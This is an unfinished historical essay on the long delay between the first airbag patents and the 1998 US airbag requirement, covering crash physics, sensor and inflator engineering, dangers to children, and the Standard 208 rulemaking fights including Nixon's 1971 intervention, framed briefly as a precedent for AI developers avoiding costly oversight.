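# Airbags in American cars from the 1953 patent to the 1998 requirement, and what the delay suggests about costly AI oversight

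## What is an airbag, and who sets car safety rules in the United States?

An airbag is a fabric cushion inside a car's steering wheel or dashboard. It fills with gas within a fraction of a second of a crash and keeps the occupant from striking the car's interior. The American inventor John Hetrick received a patent for an inflatable car cushion in 1953, but United States law required airbags in all new cars only from the 1998 model year. That delay of about 45 years is a possible precedent for a current problem in artificial intelligence. Developers may hold back from costly forms of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided.

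For more than twenty of those years, carmakers, regulators, insurers and courts argued over one federal regulation, Standard 208, on protecting occupants in a crash. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is the fullest history of the argument. Albaum, who does not claim to be neutral in his foreword, was an officer of a car insurer that favored airbag requirements, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading proponent of airbags, supported the study.

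### The second collision

A car that hits a wall stops before its occupants do. They keep moving at the car's former speed until something stops them, often the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windscreen. William Haddon and James Goddard, two public health physicians, wrote about this "second collision" in the early 1960s, and Albaum thinks they may have coined the term. They argued that the second collision causes the injury, whatever caused the first, so car designers can prevent injuries even in crashes that nobody can prevent.

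Hugh De Haven survived a serious plane crash in the First World War and wondered why others had died in milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet, concluding that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across its long axis. In 1952 he told automotive engineers that people rode in cars like fragile goods that a careless shipper had left loose in the container. A report that year on Indiana State Police crash data linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car, and most of the other deaths to impacts with doors, steering assemblies and windscreens.

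Haddon estimated in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper from the late 1960s, that at least one car in five would at some point have a crash in which someone was injured by hitting the car's interior. He used the figure to rebut people who still argued that crashes were too rare to design for.

How bad the second collision is depends largely on the distance over which the person stops. If a body slows at an even rate, its deceleration equals the square of its starting speed divided by twice the stopping distance. A person moving at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity when stopping within two inches, and at about 15 times when stopping over two feet.

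A seat belt ties the occupant to the car, so both slow down together while the front of the car crumples. A lap belt alone holds the pelvis and prevents ejection, but the upper body still swings forward, which Haddon compared to an upside-down pendulum. A shoulder belt stops the swing.

An airbag puts a cushion between the occupant and the hard surfaces inside the car. When a sensor detects sudden deceleration, it releases compressed gas or sets off a gas generator to inflate the bag. The occupant sinks into the bag, which then deflates. The whole cycle takes less than half a second, according to *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the carmakers' first challenge to a rule that in practice required airbags.

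The judges in that case compared airbags and seat belts and found neither better in every respect. An airbag spreads the load over most of the body and lets the occupant slow down over two or three feet, while a belt concentrates the load on a narrow strip. Belts did better in rollovers and in crashes with more than one impact. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 crashes, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died at a speed below 60 mph.

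### Active and passive restraints

The larger difference between belts and airbags is what the occupant has to do. A belt is an active restraint, because it protects only a person who fastens it. An airbag is a passive restraint, because it works without any action by the occupant. (The regulator later preferred the word "automatic" to "passive".) A second, cheaper passive device is the automatic belt, which the U.S. Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) described as a belt that stays attached to the inside of the door and deploys without any action by the passenger.

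Haddon became the first head of the new federal safety agency in 1966 and strongly preferred passive protection. At a Senate hearing in 1967, Senator Norris Cotton asked him whether adding shoulder belts would worsen the problem of unworn belts. Haddon answered that he could not in good conscience leave out a proven device. He said he would far prefer standards that needed no cooperation from the user, like the pasteurisation of milk and the chlorination of water, but that the technology for restraints was "not quite that far along".

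In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) illustrate the difference between passive and active measures with drinking water. Purifying the public supply is a passive measure, and requiring people to boil their own water is an active one. People have to fasten a seat belt on every trip, including those most likely to crash, such as drunk or inexperienced drivers. Baker and Haddon also had evidence that persuasion was weak. In a town with two television cables, researchers broadcast professionally made belt messages on one cable only, and belt use among its viewers did not rise. Warning lights and buzzers in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, since most people found ways around them.

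Haddon's argument was persuasive in large part because few people wore seat belts. American carmakers had fitted front lap belts as standard since the start of 1964. In 1969 the agency reported that a third of motorists said they wore them where available, but that visual checks found only a fifth doing so. Evidence before the Sixth Circuit in 1972 put lap belt use at 20 to 30% and use of the lap and shoulder belts together at 1 to 5%. Local surveys found similar rates. *Seatbelt Usage in Kentucky* (Agent and Barclay, 1978) cites a 1970 Texas count in which 23% of drivers of recent cars wore belts in metropolitan areas and 10% did in small cities, and a 1971 North Carolina study in which 4.8% of drivers wore a shoulder belt.

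The same figures could also suggest that the United States needed belt laws more than it needed a new device. *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety* draws this conclusion, arguing that other countries largely solved the second collision with seat belts and that the American problem was people who did not use them. Some early results abroad support this view. The Australian state of Victoria made belts compulsory in December 1970, and over the next nine months deaths in its metropolitan areas fell by 24%, against 3% in metropolitan areas elsewhere in the country, according to Agent and Barclay. But compliance could fade, as in Ontario, where belt use rose from 23% to 75% within two months of a 1976 law and then fell to 51% by June.

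No American state had a belt law in 1970, and the federal agency had no power to pass one.

### What the 1966 Act required

That limit comes from the law that created the federal role. Until the 1960s, state and local governments were responsible for road safety, and the usual advice was to drive carefully. In 1965, Senate hearings and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* turned attention to the car itself. General Motors then admitted that it had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, which undercut the industry's case for voluntary standards. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

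In the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, Congress required each safety standard to be "practicable", meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be "stated in objective terms". The U.S. Code, under *Standards*, still includes all three requirements. The National Highway Safety Bureau became responsible for writing the standards, and Congress renamed it the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970.

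"Practicable" was more open to interpretation than the other quoted term. The House committee wanted the agency to consider technological ability and economic factors. The Senate committee wrote that safety should be the overriding consideration, but accepted that the agency would weigh cost, feasibility and the time makers needed to prepare. Carmakers argued in 1972 that a standard could require only what existing devices could do. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that NHTSA could require technology that makers had yet to develop, provided it did not ask for the impossible or put a company out of business.

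Later court rulings added to the meaning of "practicable." *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (Jones, 1988), written by NHTSA's chief counsel, lists several of these additions, including a duty to weigh costs as well as benefits and a duty to consider public acceptance. The second duty came from a 1979 appeals court ruling that no safety standard is practicable unless motorists will use the system. This gave opponents of a passive restraint rule a legal argument that had little to do with whether the device worked.

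The Sixth Circuit read "objective" more narrowly, to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, never on anyone's opinion. This requirement follows from how the rules are enforced. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the 1966 penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series, so they need to know that a government test will give the same result as their own.

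Congress also specified that the standards should concern performance. A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve in a test and leaves the design to the maker, whereas a design standard names the device. Carmakers and their critics readily agreed on performance standards. In 1959 a spokesman for the manufacturers had asked for rules that set out results but not methods, which kept engineering decisions inside the companies. William Stieglitz, an independent safety engineer who supported federal standards, also thought government should define the safety objective and leave the method to the designer. The Senate committee expected suppliers to compete to meet or beat the target. Reformers may also have liked performance standards because an agency could set a target that existing equipment couldn't meet.

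In practice, it was hard to keep design standards and performance standards separate. The first Standard 208, issued in 1967, required carmakers to install seat belts. The agency conceded that this was close to dictating a design and explained that medical and engineering research did not yet allow anything more general. When it later rewrote the rule in terms of performance, the carmakers replied that only an airbag could pass, so the rule was in effect an airbag mandate. The Sixth Circuit found nothing in the evidence to contradict them.

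The Act covered new vehicles and equipment, and a companion law, the Highway Safety Act of 1966, dealt with drivers. The companion law had the federal government set uniform standards for state safety programmes, and from 1969 a state without an approved programme could lose 10% of its federal highway aid. The states had always written the rules of the road, and the House committee insisted that they keep control of the working programmes. NHTSA could therefore require belts in every new car but could not require anyone to wear them. With belt use at a fifth, the agency had an obvious reason to look for protection that could be built into the car.

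### The 30 mph barrier test

In May 1970, NHTSA proposed a crash test for passive protection, meaning protection that requires no action by the car's occupants. A car runs head-on into a fixed barrier at 30 mph with dummies in the seats, and nobody buckles them in. Instruments measure the forces on each dummy, including the deceleration of its head and chest. The car passes if the readings stay below set injury limits and no dummy leaves the car. The impact is about as severe as a head-on crash between two identical cars, each travelling at 30 mph.

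The agency also wanted side-impact and rollover tests, and a 1971 version added frontal impacts at an angle, but most later disputes were about the head-on test.

At first, the crash test's weak point was the dummy. NHTSA had borrowed the specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose own subcommittee regarded it as a general guide for research. It allowed the neck to be stiff or flexible and the construction of the head and chest to vary, so two dummies that both met it could give different readings in the same car. NHTSA defended the choice as the best available and promised to disregard a failed government test if the dummies explained the difference. The Sixth Circuit thought this made the problem worse, because someone at the agency would have to judge what had caused the difference. The judges accepted the agency's decision to require passive restraints but found that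 the dummy did not meet the requirement of objectivity.

### Main events

By 1983 Standard 208 had been through about 60 rulemaking notices, by the Supreme Court's count. These are the turning points:

- **1953:** Hetrick receives his patent.
- **1966:** Congress passes the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act.
- **1967:** The first Standard 208 requires seat belts.
- **1969–70:** The agency proposes passive restraints and then issues a rule requiring them.
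- **1972:** The Sixth Circuit upholds the choice of passive restraints but faults the test dummy.
- **1974:** Congress bars rules that rely on the ignition interlock, a device that keeps a car from starting until the people in front fasten their belts.
- **1976:** Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the passive restraint requirement.
- **1977:** His successor, Brock Adams, issues a new one, to take effect in stages from the 1982 model year.
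- **1981:** NHTSA rescinds it.
- **1983:** The Supreme Court rules that the agency failed to justify the rescission.
- **1986:** A replacement rule begins a four-year phase-in on 1 September, the date the Justice Department gave in a later Supreme Court case.
- **1991:** Congress requires airbags by name.
- **1998:** The airbag requirement covers all new cars and light trucks, the last stage in Kratzke (1995), *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*.

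## Why could the 1950s patents not be built?

In a 30 mph crash, an airbag has about 40 milliseconds to detect the impact and fill. Neither John Hetrick nor Walter Linderer, a Munich engineer who patented a similar cushion, had a sensor or a gas supply that could work that fast. Other engineers did not find both until about 1970. By then their tests had also shown that a bag fast enough to save an adult could kill a child leaning against it, which was a harder problem.

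### Hetrick and Linderer

Hetrick worked as a civilian engineering technician at military bases in Pennsylvania. In an interview for Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, he traced the idea to a Sunday drive in spring 1952, when he swerved into a ditch to avoid a rock and he and his wife threw out their hands to keep their daughter from hitting the dashboard. He also remembered repairing a Navy torpedo in 1944, when escaping compressed air blew its canvas cover up to the ceiling. He sketched for two weeks, spent about $250 on the application and filed it on 5 August 1952. He received the patent on 18 August 1953.

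Hetrick (1953), in *Safety cushion assembly for automotive vehicles*, describes a purely mechanical device. A spring holds back a weight on rollers inside a cylinder. When the car slows suddenly, the weight rolls forward and pulls a rod, which opens a valve. Compressed air then flows from a tank, perhaps in the engine compartment, through pipes to cushions on the steering wheel, the instrument panel and the glove compartment. A latch holds the valve open until the driver pulls two knobs to reset it. Hetrick wanted a cheap accessory that would fit any make of car, with a tank that owners could fill from a service-station pump.

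Linderer's trigger was electrical. According to *Airbag* (2021), a short account from the German patent office (DPMA), a hard enough blow to the bumper closed a contact, which opened the valve on a container of compressed air. His patent dates from 1951, before Hetrick's application, which Albaum treats as the first for a car. Other Americans soon applied for patents on a bag in the instrument panel, bags for everyone in the car, and a trigger.

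A New Jersey insurance firm wrote to Hetrick to order airbags, but he had no way to make them. His wife wrote to all the carmakers in Detroit. Some sent forms, which the couple filled in and returned, but they heard nothing more.

### The time available

The 30 mph barrier crash that NHTSA later chose as its test shows the size of the problem. If the front of the car crumples by 0.6 metres and the deceleration is constant, the stopping-distance formula gives a deceleration of about 150 metres per second squared, or 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). The car stops after about 90 milliseconds.

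After a time *t*, an unbelted occupant has moved forward relative to the car by ½ × 150 × *t*² metres. Airbag engineers later decided that an occupant should move no more than five inches (0.127 metres) before the bag is full, because anyone further forward would meet a bag that is still expanding. The occupant moves that far in about 41 milliseconds. A driver's bag takes about 30 milliseconds to fill, which leaves about 11 milliseconds to detect the crash. In that time the car slows by less than 4 mph from its initial 30 mph, and the occupant moves less than a centimetre.

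The calculation assumes a head-on crash into a rigid wall, an occupant who starts in a normal position and no friction from the seat. It also depends on how the front of the car crumples:

| Front of the car | Occupant has moved five inches after | Time left for the sensor | Speed the car has lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crumples 0.6 m at constant deceleration | 41 ms | 11 ms | 1.7 m/s |
| Crumples 0.6 m, resisting more as it crumples | 49 ms | 19 ms | 1.2 m/s |
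| Crumples 0.4 m at constant deceleration | 34 ms | 4 ms | 0.8 m/s |

A front that starts soft and stiffens, as in the second row, is closer to a real car. It gives the sensor more time but a weaker signal, because the car has lost even less speed by the time the sensor must trigger. The last row shows why small cars are harder to protect. Real deceleration comes in spikes as successive parts of the structure hit the wall. A sensor near the bumper detects the crash before the passenger compartment slows much. General Motors later fitted a detector to the bumper and set the sensors on the car body to trigger at 18 g and 30 g, both above the 15 g average in the first row.

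Ford concluded in the late 1950s that a bag had to inflate within 40 milliseconds. In 1968, Ford and its supplier Eaton wanted the sensor to send a signal within 20 milliseconds.

Hetrick's weight could hardly have met such a limit. In the first crash in the table, even a loose weight with no spring needs about 12 milliseconds to slide one centimetre, which would use up all the time allowed for the sensor before any air moved. He also meant the cushions to inflate under heavy braking, when a car slows at about 1 g, a small fraction of its deceleration in a serious crash. His device would therefore have put a cushion in front of drivers who were still trying to steer. Linderer's bumper contact could have reacted faster, but only to a crash that struck the bumper.

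The air supply was also inadequate. The front passenger bag that Ford and Eaton later developed held nine to ten cubic feet, or about 270 litres, at roughly 2 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. Ignoring the cooling of the gas, filling it takes about 1.3 litres of gas stored at 3,500 psi, the pressure Ford and Eaton used. At 150 psi, a generous figure for a service-station pump, filling this one bag takes about 30 litres. To fill it in 30 milliseconds, the air would have to flow at about nine cubic metres a second, more than any ordinary valve and pipe could carry.

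### From life rafts to the Eaton bag

Carmakers took up the idea within a few years and soon ran into the same two obstacles. Albaum dates Ford's first work to 1957 and General Motors' to 1960. Ralph Nader, in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, put both at about 1958 and complained that the companies had dropped the subject and would not discuss it with outside researchers. Ford researchers timed the inflation of rubber life rafts, which was slow enough to support colleagues who thought 40 milliseconds was impossible. *Invention & Technology* also links Ford's loss of interest to its 1956 safety package of belts and padding, which executives blamed for poor sales.

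Carl Clark, a researcher at the Martin aircraft company, avoided both obstacles by inflating the bags before the crash. Clark, Blechschmidt and Gordon (1964), in *Impact Protection With the “Airstop” Restraint System*, described drop tests and a test crash of a DC-7 airliner. They found that their seat passed on a third or less of the vehicle's load to the person in it. Inflating the bags early could suit an aircraft whose crew had some warning, but a driver cannot steer from behind a full bag. They suggested that a car's bags might inflate when the driver pressed a control, braked abruptly or hit something with the bumper. In 1966 Clark told a House committee that nobody had yet developed a way to inflate and deflate the bags fast enough.

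By then Eaton, Yale and Towne, a large supplier to the car industry, was working on airbags. Accounts differ on who started the project. Invention & Technology gives the main role to David Peter Hass, who had chosen the gas-filled bag as his master's thesis topic at Chrysler's engineering institute in 1955. Chrysler had put him to work on transmissions, and Eaton recruited him in 1964. The Truth About Cars' *Automotive Archaeology* instead credits William Carey, an Eaton executive who wanted to protect children on school buses, and Charles Simon, a scientist. In that account the project began with $100,000 and studies of popcorn and party balloons, and grew to 100 people, with $35 million from Eaton and $100 million from carmakers. Both accounts could be true, since Hass may have done the engineering on a project that Carey sold to the company.

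Two developments in 1966 brought Ford back to airbag work. Eaton successfully tested a pre-inflated bag, and the U.S. Army produced a valve at its White Sands range that a detonation opened fast enough to make stored gas worth trying again. In the joint design, a folded nylon bag surrounded a vessel of high-pressure nitrogen. When a sensor closed, a detonator about as powerful as a .22 rifle cartridge released the gas through a tube into the bag. The engineers concentrated on the right front seat and kept the lap belt for rollovers and second impacts.

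Kemmerer, Chute and Hass presented the results to the Society of Automotive Engineers in January 1968, in *Automatic Inflatable Occupant Restraint System*. Adding an airbag to a lap belt significantly reduced the load on the belt and the deceleration of the head and chest, by 50 to 70% and 40 to 50% respectively, according to Invention & Technology. The tests also showed that the bag had to deflate quickly and that the driver needed a bag too.

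These were mostly sled tests; Albaum counts 42 of them and one crash into a barrier. A sled carries a seat and a dummy along a track and stops them abruptly, so it can show whether an inflated bag cushions a body, but not whether a sensor will detect a real crash while the front of a car is collapsing around it. When University of Michigan researchers crashed four Ford Galaxies for NHTSA in 1971, the results raised doubts about using sleds to predict how the bags would perform in cars.

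In the most striking result in the 1968 paper, live primates survived decelerations of 57 g with the airbag, while the best of the other systems tested produced fatal injuries at 40 g. The primates were baboons, and Snyder, Young and Snow (1969) called their work preliminary in *Experimental impact protection with advanced restraint systems*. They compared the airbag with a harness whose shoulder straps formed an inverted Y, although Invention & Technology reports that the comparison was with ordinary seat belts. The result has a similar limit, because the bags were already full when the sled stopped. The tests therefore gave strong evidence that an inflated cushion protects a body, but no evidence on whether a cushion could inflate in time.

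Even the partners disagreed about how long the remaining work would take. In January 1968 an Eaton spokesman told *The New York Times* that the system could be ready in three or four years, but a Ford spokesman thought ten years was more likely.

### The sensor and the gas

Allen Breed, a New Jersey engineer, built a crash sensor that cost about five dollars, using mechanisms from the time-delay fuzes of munitions. A magnet holds a steel ball at one end of a smooth tube. In a crash the ball breaks free, slides along the tube and touches two electrical contacts, which set off the airbag. Air squeezing past the ball slows it down, so the distance it travels depends mainly on how much speed the car has lost. A sharp, brief jolt from a pothole does not carry it to the contacts. Hetrick's spring-held weight had no comparable mechanism for distinguishing a jolt from a crash.

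Invention & Technology dates this sensor to 1969, The Truth About Cars to around 1967, and ConsumerAffairs' *A Short History of the Airbag* to the late 1960s. The Truth About Cars also lists the sensor with Breed's bag that lets gas escape through its folds, as though both dated from the same period, but ConsumerAffairs dates Breed's patent on a venting bag to 1991.

Stored nitrogen was heavy and bulky, and Eaton had avoided explosive gas generators because it feared heat and toxic fumes. In 1968 engineers at the Thiokol Chemical Corporation began trying solid rocket propellants. They settled on sodium azide, a compound that burns to produce nitrogen with very little carbon monoxide. The Truth About Cars credits John Pietz, a chemist at Talley Defense Systems, who began work on sodium azide the same year after General Motors asked the firm for something faster than compressed air. Both accounts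 could well be true. A recent medical review, *Motor Vehicle Safety*, combines the separate work on sensors and gas, crediting Breed with sensors that ignite sodium azide and fill a bag in under 30 milliseconds.

Powder-driven inflators were not fast enough at first. Commercial Motor's *Safety cushion inflation system* (September 1969) described an Olin Corporation prototype that used a thimbleful of explosive powder to fill a one-cubic-foot bag in 40 to 50 milliseconds. A modern driver's bag is more than twice that size and fills in 30 milliseconds, and the Ford and Eaton passenger bag was nine or ten times that size. When General Motors sold cars with airbags a few years later, it used a powder charge for the driver's bag but combined compressed gas with a charge for the much larger passenger bag.

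### Noise and accidental firing

In July 1968, at Eaton's request, William Haddon brought the company together with four carmakers to discuss how an airbag might injure occupants. They talked most about noise. Bags inflating in a small car had produced 160 decibels, louder than a shotgun blast, along with a sudden rise in air pressure. A year later Robert Carter of NHTSA told a public meeting that the problem seemed solved, because 91 people had sat in a car while an oversized bag went off and none had suffered pain or ear damage. But that test used only one bag, and a 1970 study for the agency estimated that up to 30% of occupants would lose some hearing if all the front and rear bags inflated together, as a rule covering every seat might require.

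Carter also said that no bag had gone off by mistake in road tests, and that drivers had kept control when engineers set one off deliberately. The carmakers answered that a few test cars were not enough to settle whether bags would fire accidentally. Ford's chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, said that an airbag needed reliability comparable to a spacecraft's. In a separate 1970 talk, General Motors argued that only long tests of large numbers of units could establish that reliability.

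The arithmetic supports the concern about accidental firings. Americans had 79 million cars in 1965. If every one had carried airbags and one car in 100,000 had an accidental firing each year, there would have been about 800 a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 car-years of driving without one. But a company can gather that much experience only by putting many airbags on the road, so the argument could also justify waiting indefinitely.

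Bags also failed to fire when they should have. Frey tried to demonstrate one outside the August 1969 meeting, but when he pressed the button nothing happened. According to The Truth About Cars, Henry Ford II was so angry that he cancelled the programme for a time. Two more test units, both from the Rocket Research Corporation, failed in spring 1972, one because a bad crimp let the gas escape and the other because of a soldering fault. These were manufacturing defects, which a company can find and correct.

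### The child in front of the bag

An airbag must inflate quickly to be useful, but that speed endangers an out-of-position occupant, a person too close to the bag when it inflates. If the face of a passenger bag has to travel half a metre in 30 milliseconds, it averages about 17 metres per second, or 37 mph. An adult sitting back in the seat meets the bag once it has filled, but a child standing at the dashboard is struck by fabric moving faster than the car was travelling.

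General Motors described the danger at the August 1969 meeting. In one test, a dummy of a six-year-old rested against the instrument panel, and the bag threw it back with lethal force. In another, a small female dummy without a belt slid completely under the bag. Ford's tests that summer and autumn produced similar results, which Frey presented at an international conference in May 1970. The bag might kill a standing child whose face was close to it. In angled crashes between cars, the bag opened late and did little good, and the inflation bent the instrument panel and broke windscreens. Ford's redesigned bag seemed to protect the standing child but bent the panel even more.

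Carey said in the 1990s that Eaton's earliest research had shown the risk to unbelted or out-of-position children, and that the company had not hidden it from carmakers or regulators. The record at least partly supports him, since pressure on an out-of-position occupant was on the agenda in July 1968.

General Motors then paid for experiments at Wayne State University, where Lawrence Patrick and Gerald Nyquist used baboons in place of small children. They tied the animals out of the normal seating position and inflated airbags against them. Some deployments seriously injured or killed the animals. The company cited this research in 1971 when it asked NHTSA for more time.

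In May 1972, at the conference where Patrick presented the baboon results, its engineers reported several remedies. They varied the rate of inflation so that the bag pushed less hard in a milder crash, used porous fabric, and made the cushion unroll from the lower part of the instrument panel. With these changes, dummies of three-year-olds gave favourable readings when sitting and standing out of position. *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems* (Klove and Oglesby, 1972) discusses this work, along with rebound, toxic gas, noise and reliability.

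Albaum is too generous in calling this the solution to the problem. Two years earlier, General Motors had conceded that it could not test for forces on the neck with its dummies, and a child near an inflating bag can be hit on the head and neck. The remedies reduced the danger in the positions the engineers tested, but real children do not stay in those positions, and airbags did later kill children.

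### When a usable airbag existed

The best estimate of when airbags became workable for an adult sitting normally in a large car that crashes head-on is between 1972 and 1974. *Human Volunteer and Anthropomorphic Dummy Tests of General Motors Driver Air Cushion* (Smith, Gulash and Baker, 1974) describes 40 tests on human volunteers at eight levels of severity, up to the equivalent of a 30 mph barrier crash in a full-size car. The volunteers had little more than scrapes, bruises and reddened skin. Carmakers had also begun to put airbags in cars that people drove. Ford built 831 Mercurys with passenger airbags for the 1972 model year, and General Motors followed with a trial fleet of 1,000 Chevrolets for 1973. In December 1972 the Sixth Circuit found that engineers had solved or were working on the problems of noise, sensor reliability and danger to out-of-position occupants.

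By 1972 nobody could still argue, as skeptics at Ford had in the 1950s, that a bag could not fill in time. One could fairly choose a later date for when airbags became practical, because the companies had little experience with small cars or angled crashes and no one had shown that the bags were safe for an unrestrained child. But these were reasons to improve the device or introduce it in stages.

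Engineering problems explain roughly the first 20 years of the delay. Another 25 years passed before the law required airbags in every new car. At the time, American patents lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Hetrick's expired in August 1970, although some accounts say 1971. He never earned any money from it.

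## Why did the first federal rules fail between 1969 and 1974?

In July 1969, NHTSA announced that it might require passive restraints in every new car by January 1972, 30 months later. In March 1974 it was still only proposing a requirement, and the deadline was again about 30 months away. The agency had begun by asking for more than engineers could deliver, so carmakers had good grounds for many of their requests for delay. Then President Nixon told his officials to hold the rule back, and a court rejected the crash test dummy. The ignition interlock, a stopgap that forced people to buckle up, made drivers so angry that Congress gave itself the power to block later rules.

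### The moving deadline

John Volpe, Nixon's Secretary of Transportation, was at first skeptical about airbags. Joan Claybrook, who worked at the agency, told Albaum that a presentation with films of crash tests, which the staff arranged in late spring 1969, won him over. On 26 June he approved an advance notice, which invites comments before an agency proposes a rule. Its title, "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems", named a device, although the 1966 Act called for performance standards.

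The agency said the airbag was in its "final development stages". That May it had told a Senate committee that it expected airbags in most 1972 models, much earlier than Ford had forecast in 1968. Domestic and foreign carmakers asked for more time.

Douglas Toms, who became head of the agency at the end of 1969, issued the formal proposal in May 1970. He moved the deadline back by only a year and greatly expanded the requirements to include passive protection for every seat in frontal crashes, side impacts and rollovers. More than 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and Toms wrote that any avoidable delay would be "unconscionable".

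Nobody could build such a car in 1970. Ford had so far worked only on the right front seat of a standard-size car. General Motors had tried cushions for every seat, but the head and chest readings did not reliably stay within safe limits, and the rear cushion was too loud when it inflated with the front ones. Toms hoped for bags that would wrap around the occupant in rollovers and side impacts. Even Eaton, which wanted to sell airbags to the whole industry, said it was impossible to cover every seat, car size and crash direction on the agency's timetable. It asked the agency to concentrate on frontal crashes, which killed and injured the most people.

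Several groups suggested starting smaller. General Motors offered to put airbags in 150,000 cars in the 1973 model year and in all its cars and light trucks by autumn 1974. The insurer Allstate proposed beginning with the right front seat. The Center for Auto Safety, which Ralph Nader had helped to start, wanted passive restraints in cars bought by the federal government and in a minimum share of each company's output. Toms rejected a trial of optional airbags because he feared that the public would not buy them, as had happened with Ford's safety package in 1956. His fear was reasonable, but without a trial the agency had almost no evidence from real roads to support its case.

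The 1966 Act may also have discouraged a gradual start. Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, complained in 1971 that the law did not let the agency phase in a rule one car line at a time, and said an official had advised him to seek a change in the law.

NHTSA issued a "final" rule in November 1970 and another in March 1971. The deadline moved as follows:

| Date | Step | Deadline for passive protection |
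|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Advance notice | 1 January 1972 |
| May 1970 | Proposal | 1 January 1973, for every seat in frontal, side and rollover crashes |
| November 1970 | First "final" rule | 1 July 1973 for front seats, 1 July 1974 for rear seats |
| March 1971 | Second "final" rule | 15 August 1973 for front seats in head-on crashes, 15 August 1975 for every seat and crash type |
| October 1971 | Amendment, adopted February 1972 | 15 August 1975; until then, makers could fit belts with an ignition interlock |
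| December 1972 | Sixth Circuit ruling | None until a reasonable time after NHTSA specified a better dummy |
| March 1974 | New proposal | Start of the 1977 model year, for front seats only |

Each change to the rule before 1972 responded to a complaint from the carmakers. They later argued in court that the constant revisions proved the agency was acting irresponsibly. The Sixth Circuit, which had counted 24 notices by then, was unsympathetic because the carmakers had requested almost all of the changes, most of which had relaxed or delayed the rule.

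### The White House intervention

The carmakers had until Monday 3 May 1971 to challenge the March rule in court. In the days before that deadline, the dispute reached the President.

White House staff were wary of the rule before any carmaker came to see Nixon about it. *Nixon & Detroit* (2002), a document collection from the public television series Frontline, includes talking points that an aide wrote for Nixon on 22 April. They advised him to tell Volpe that no regulation should go out until the industry had agreed to it and the White House had reviewed it. A day earlier, Peter Flanigan, Nixon's adviser on business matters, had warned that people might think the President had "sold out" if he met the heads of all four American carmakers and then decided in their favor. Flanigan suggested separate meetings.

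On 27 April, Henry Ford II, the company's chairman, and Iacocca spent 35 minutes in the Oval Office with Nixon and his domestic affairs assistant, John Ehrlichman. Nixon secretly taped the conversation. According to the transcript, Frontline's *The Meeting*, he told his visitors that his views were "extremely pro-business" before either had made a case. Ford said that safety, emissions and bumper rules would add between $100 and $800 to the price of a car over the next four years. Iacocca predicted that the Pinto, which sold for $1,919, would cost nearly $3,000 by 1975, and that the Japanese would take the market. He also said that the company had removed an explosive charge from its test equipment because no one there would volunteer to drive with it.

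Ehrlichman said that the department could suspend its order, and Iacocca replied that his lawyers had confirmed this. Nixon promised to look into the airbag rule but said he would not judge it until he had heard the other side. The log of another tape from that afternoon, the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 251-17*, lists Volpe, a seat belt requirement and its cost among the topics.

Three days later, Ehrlichman telephoned Volpe. According to Frontline's transcript, *Conversation with Sec. Volpe*, he said the President wanted the order suspended so that the companies would not have to sue on Monday. He explained that Nixon had come to think the rule was a bad idea and that the carmakers were "basically our friends". Volpe predicted an avalanche of hostile editorials and said Nixon had not heard both sides. He added that Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, had told him the company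 could meet the 1973 deadline if the agency allowed it certain options. Volpe finally agreed to ask his lawyers about a 30-day postponement. The carmakers took the rule to the Sixth Circuit anyway.

On 12 May, Volpe wrote to Nixon by hand. He promised to carry out the President's wishes, asked for a chance to present the facts first, and suggested that Nixon talk to Cole. The next day Nixon met another General Motors executive, chairman James Roche, who spoke about the danger of airbags going off by accident. Volpe got his meeting, but Nixon told him the decision would stand.

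In a memorandum of 9 August, Flanigan reminded Nixon that he and Ehrlichman had told Volpe to take no action to make airbags mandatory, and had asked that Toms stop discussing airbags in public. In a memorandum of 8 September, he reported that Volpe had negotiated a revised rule with the industry, to take effect in the 1977 model year, and that the heads of the four companies called it "very reasonable". Volpe then asked for 1976, to soften the political reaction, and Nixon agreed after Flanigan assured him that the companies would accept it. Flanigan added that "for political purposes" the companies would say publicly that they had wanted a later date.

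The public knew none of this when NHTSA announced the postponement on 1 October 1971. Nader suspected White House pressure and sued for the documents, but in January 1972 a federal court refused to order their release, ruling that they were internal government correspondence.

In September 1994, Ehrlichman testified in a Pennsylvania lawsuit against General Motors that Nixon had told him to order Volpe "to stop those regulations". Ehrlichman had his own handwritten notes and the meeting transcripts to work from, and Flanigan's August memorandum gives much the same account. Without that support, his testimony would be weak evidence, because he was describing events 23 years old and had gone to prison for perjury and other Watergate crimes. His claim that Nixon also wanted a political contribution from the companies has less support. In a memorandum of 17 May 1971, Ehrlichman asked another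 aide, Charles Colson, to make sure Ford and General Motors knew that the President himself had ordered the reconsideration, but he did not mention money.

The record shows that Nixon ordered the delay and that the carmakers approved its terms in advance. But Americans might not have had airbags in 1973 even without his order. General Motors was still working on the danger airbags posed to children in 1971, and NHTSA conceded that October that carmakers could meet the 1973 date in all their cars only with severe financial hardship. The test dummy was also inadequate, and the court's ruling on it would have cancelled the 1973 deadline anyway.

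### Who thought of the interlock?

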